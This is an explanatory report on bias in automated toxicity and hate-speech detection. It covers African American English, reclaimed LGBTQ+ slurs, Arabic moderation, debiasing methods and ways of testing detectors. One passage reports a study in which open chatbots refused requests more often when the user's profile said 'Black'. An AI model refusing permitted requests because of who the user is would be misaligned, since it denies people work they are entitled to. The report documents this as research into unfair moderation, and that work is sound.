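Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found a similar gap in toxic-bert, a widely used forerunner of Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective. On 10,000 tweets in each dialect, the average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard American English. The average scores for "identity hate" were 0.046 and 0.005. The detector flagged a larger share of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes.

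This study has the same weaknesses as the 2019 ones. Ghimire used Blodgett and colleagues' model to identify the dialect and assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the difference. Some of those tweets may have been abusive.

False alarms can also affect the language models that are replacing older detectors. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Deas and colleagues showing that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed African American language from the text used to train language models. African American language made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. A model trained on so little of a dialect has had little chance to learn which of its expressions are friendly.

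Results for chatbots are mixed. Haq and Saldías gave two recent open models the same tasks in different forms. The models refused more often when the user's profile said "Black", but almost never when the instructions were in AAE. This is weak evidence about how such models would judge real AAE posts, because the experiment measured refusals and the researchers wrote the AAE instructions with the help of a language model. Settling that question would require comparing current models' verdicts with AAE speakers' labels.

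### Errors on reclaimed slurs

For reclaimed slurs, the evidence is more direct because some researchers asked the communities concerned. In an early study, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran a widely used toxicity-scoring service on tweets by prominent American drag queens, and many of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recount this study and its explanation, "mock impoliteness", in which people trade insults to build solidarity and cope with hostility. The comparison does not isolate reclaimed slurs, since toxicity scores also rise with ordinary rudeness and can stay low for politely worded racism.

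HateCheck, the collection of test cases that Goyal and colleagues used, separates slurs from swearing. The four detectors that its creators tested correctly classified almost all the harmless swearing, but only 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues found that a small 2025 model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, still flagged 52% of the reclaimed-slur cases, though its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech.

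Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a tweet author's identity in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They collected tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and chose those that used a slur in a possibly harmless way and that Detoxify had rated highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs into each in turn. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged the texts, with two labelling each one.

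The annotators called 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not. Some of this gap came from the instructions, which listed two kinds of harm that counted for everyone and nine that counted only when an outsider wrote the post, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority. The instructions may also help explain why these annotators agreed far more than the communities that Chance and colleagues studied. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 cases in which one annotator said "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

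Even so, the five systems tested were far from matching the annotators' judgments. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the texts that annotators judged harmful if written by a group member, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful by that standard. The systems did worse when the wording made the author's membership clear, such as by calling the group "us". On those texts, no system had a precision above 19% in any version of the test.

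In the templates, the language models also relied more on the specific slur than the annotators did. The choice among the eight slurs explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels, but at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the model was given no information about the author. All five systems date from 2024 or earlier, and using Detoxify to help choose the tweets made the test especially hard for similar detectors.

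More recently, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) described a competition in which nineteen teams built systems to identify reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms in social media posts. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+.

| Language | Posts | Reclaimed, by majority label | Annotators' alpha | Best F1 |
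|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The F1 scores in the table come from the text-only task and weight the reclaimed and non-reclaimed classes equally. A system that never labeled a post as reclaimed would score about 0.48 in English, so 0.64 is a modest result. The winning English system used Claude 4.5 Haiku with a database of reclaimed terms.

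The high Italian score may partly reflect memorised words. Several respellings of one Italian slur appeared only in reclaimed posts, while 451 of 456 posts containing "trans" were not reclaimed. The English labels are also doubtful. In one post counted as reclaimed, the writer uses a slur for transgender people as slang for a car part and says transgender people are too fabulous for such abbreviations. Annotators agreed so little (alpha of 0.16) that some of the systems' apparent errors are probably reasonable readings.

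Wrongful removals also happen where the rules permit reclaimed slurs. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that the company removed and then restored after the Oversight Board raised them. In two, a Greek drag queen and a Turkish-speaking man in Berlin each used an anti-gay slur for themselves. A third told the story of a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur. Meta accepted that its policy allowed all five. A ground truth based on Meta's first decisions would have counted these removals as correct.

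### Arabic

A similar mistake occurred earlier in Arabic, which has many dialects. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer life in Arabic culture posted pictures of words that people use to insult men they see as effeminate, and Meta removed the post. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) overturned the removal because an exception in the hate-speech policy covered the post.

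Meta had been giving its moderators guidance in English for reviewing posts in other languages. The Oversight Board recommended translating it into the Arabic dialects its moderators use and seeking advice in each country from the minorities that slurs target. It also held that Meta could not judge its enforcement by overall performance alone and had to consider the effects on particular marginalised groups. For a tester, this means scoring a system's performance on Arabic posts separately for each dialect and community.

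Detectors can also fail Arabic speakers by missing attacks. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and on hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. PolyGuard, a language model trained for moderation in 17 languages, wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences and missed 16% of the hateful ones. In English, the figures were 61% and 0.7%.

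The difference in misses is the firmer finding, because PolyGuard flagged so many harmless cases in every language that the spread between languages was no larger than chance would produce. The researchers also treated Arabic as one language, so their results cannot show which dialects fare worst. They work for or advise a company that sells moderation systems and develops the kind of detection they propose. However, they tested none of its products, and they published the results for individual cases.

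A current general-purpose model can make comparable mistakes, as GPT-5.6 Terra did when it flagged religious advice in Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic comments.

### Relabelling and matched pairs

The most direct way to find hidden false alarms is to have speakers of the dialect label the posts. A tester should recruit them for their knowledge of the dialect, not their race, and have several of them label each post.

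They don't need to label everything. In the opening example, AAE speakers could check a random 100 of the 190 flagged posts. If they found 76 harmless, the tester could estimate that about 144 of the 190 flags were false alarms. Comparing dialects takes more labels. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if most dialects have an error rate of 10%, a test needs about 200 posts per dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a dialect with a 20% rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% rate. To compare false positive rates, all of these posts must be harmless.

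Matched pairs express the same message in two dialects, so a fair detector should treat both versions alike. This test doesn't assume that the dialects contain equal amounts of abuse. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, 95%. Pairs can also test grammar separately from swearing. Ghimire suggests "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", which differ only by the inoffensive word "is".

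Writing good pairs requires someone fluent in both dialects. Testers should also include hateful pairs to check that the detector catches attacks in either dialect, because a detector that flags nothing would pass every harmless pair.

### Changing the detector or its training labels

Developers have also tried to remove the bias during training. For *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several methods on 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two 2019 collections:

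- A dialect-only helper model learns to predict toxicity from the dialect alone. The main detector trains alongside it, which encourages it to learn whatever the helper cannot explain, and the developers then discard the helper.
- AFLite, a filtering method, removes training tweets that very simple models classify correctly, because such tweets may teach shortcuts.
- Another filter keeps only the third of the tweets that a detector finds hardest to learn.
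- Relabelling changes the training labels themselves. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet's label was "toxic" but a detector judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to "not toxic".

The table gives each detector's false positive rate on AAE tweets and the share of tweets it flagged in a separate collection from users who had reported their race.

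| Training method | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Dialect-only helper | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Relabelling worked best on both measures, although it changed only 954 labels, or 12% of the AAE tweets labelled toxic. The hardest-third filter reduced false positives on AAE but left the widest relative gap between Black and white authors, so a tester who checked only one measure could have misjudged it.

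The result supports correcting labels, but not with a language model. GPT-3 sometimes removed swearing when it translated, which could make a tweet seem milder than it was. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead.

The study also tested every detector against the original labels. If a harmless tweet in African American English had been labelled "toxic", a detector that correctly classified it as harmless was marked wrong. F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6 for the detector trained on relabelled tweets, but some of that drop may come from correct classifications that the test counted as errors.

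### Using information about the author

Group members and outsiders can use the same slur differently, so a detector might do better if it knew whether a post's author belonged to the group. Dorn and colleagues gave three language models this information, but it alone helped little with group members' posts. When they also gave the models four worked examples with explanations, Llama 2's precision on those posts rose from 19% to 40% and GPT-3.5's from 18% to 31%, which means most of these two models' flags were still wrong.

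Platforms seldom have a reliable statement of an author's identity. MultiPRIDE let teams use authors' profile descriptions in Italian and Spanish, but in more than half the cases their systems scored lower with the descriptions. The largest gain from using them was about 0.03. Ferrando and colleagues report one team's explanation, that profiles often contain irrelevant text such as "Music lover".

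A platform could try to infer who is gay, transgender or Black, but a mistake could expose someone or deny them the exception. Outsiders could also pose as members to escape moderation. The surrounding conversation is a safer source of context. It can show whether friends are joking or a stranger has joined in to insult someone, and a platform can use it without recording anyone's identity.

### Fewer false alarms and missed abuse

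People also attack one another in AAE, and the victims are often AAE speakers. A platform that simply becomes more lenient towards the dialect may leave more of this abuse up. Suppose the platform in the opening example raises the threshold for AAE posts, so that the detector flags 60 posts instead of 190, including 30 of the 50 that AAE speakers call hateful. The false positive rate falls from 15.3% to 3.2%, but recall falls from 90% to 60%.

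The change spares 115 harmless posts and leaves up 15 more hateful ones. It reduces total harm only if missing a hateful post is less than about 7.7 times as bad as removing a harmless one (115 / 15). AAE speakers have a strong claim to help set that ratio, because they suffer much of the harm from both errors. A separate threshold for AAE depends on guessing whether a post is in that dialect, and abusers could imitate AAE to avoid removal.

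The same change can sometimes reduce both errors. In Dorn and colleagues' experiment, giving Llama 2 author information and worked examples raised the share of outsiders' harmful posts it caught from 54% to 81% and also improved its precision on group members' posts. With GPT-3.5, this change lowered the share caught from 64% to 53%. A developer therefore has to measure both errors for each model before adopting such a fix.

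The test should also include posts that the general pool considered harmless. Suppose AAE speakers find that 30 of those 800 posts are hateful, perhaps because they recognise insults that outsiders miss. The original detector flagged none of the 30, so its recall is 56% (45 of 80) instead of 90%. A tester who asked AAE speakers to review only the flagged posts would correct the false alarms but not find these misses.

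A low false positive rate can be a sign that a detector cannot interpret a dialect. Sabadin and colleagues tested detectors in 11 languages. The larger of the two Qwen3Guard models had its lowest false positive rate in Hindi written in Latin letters, where it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless cases. It also missed 77% of the hateful cases, more than in any other language.
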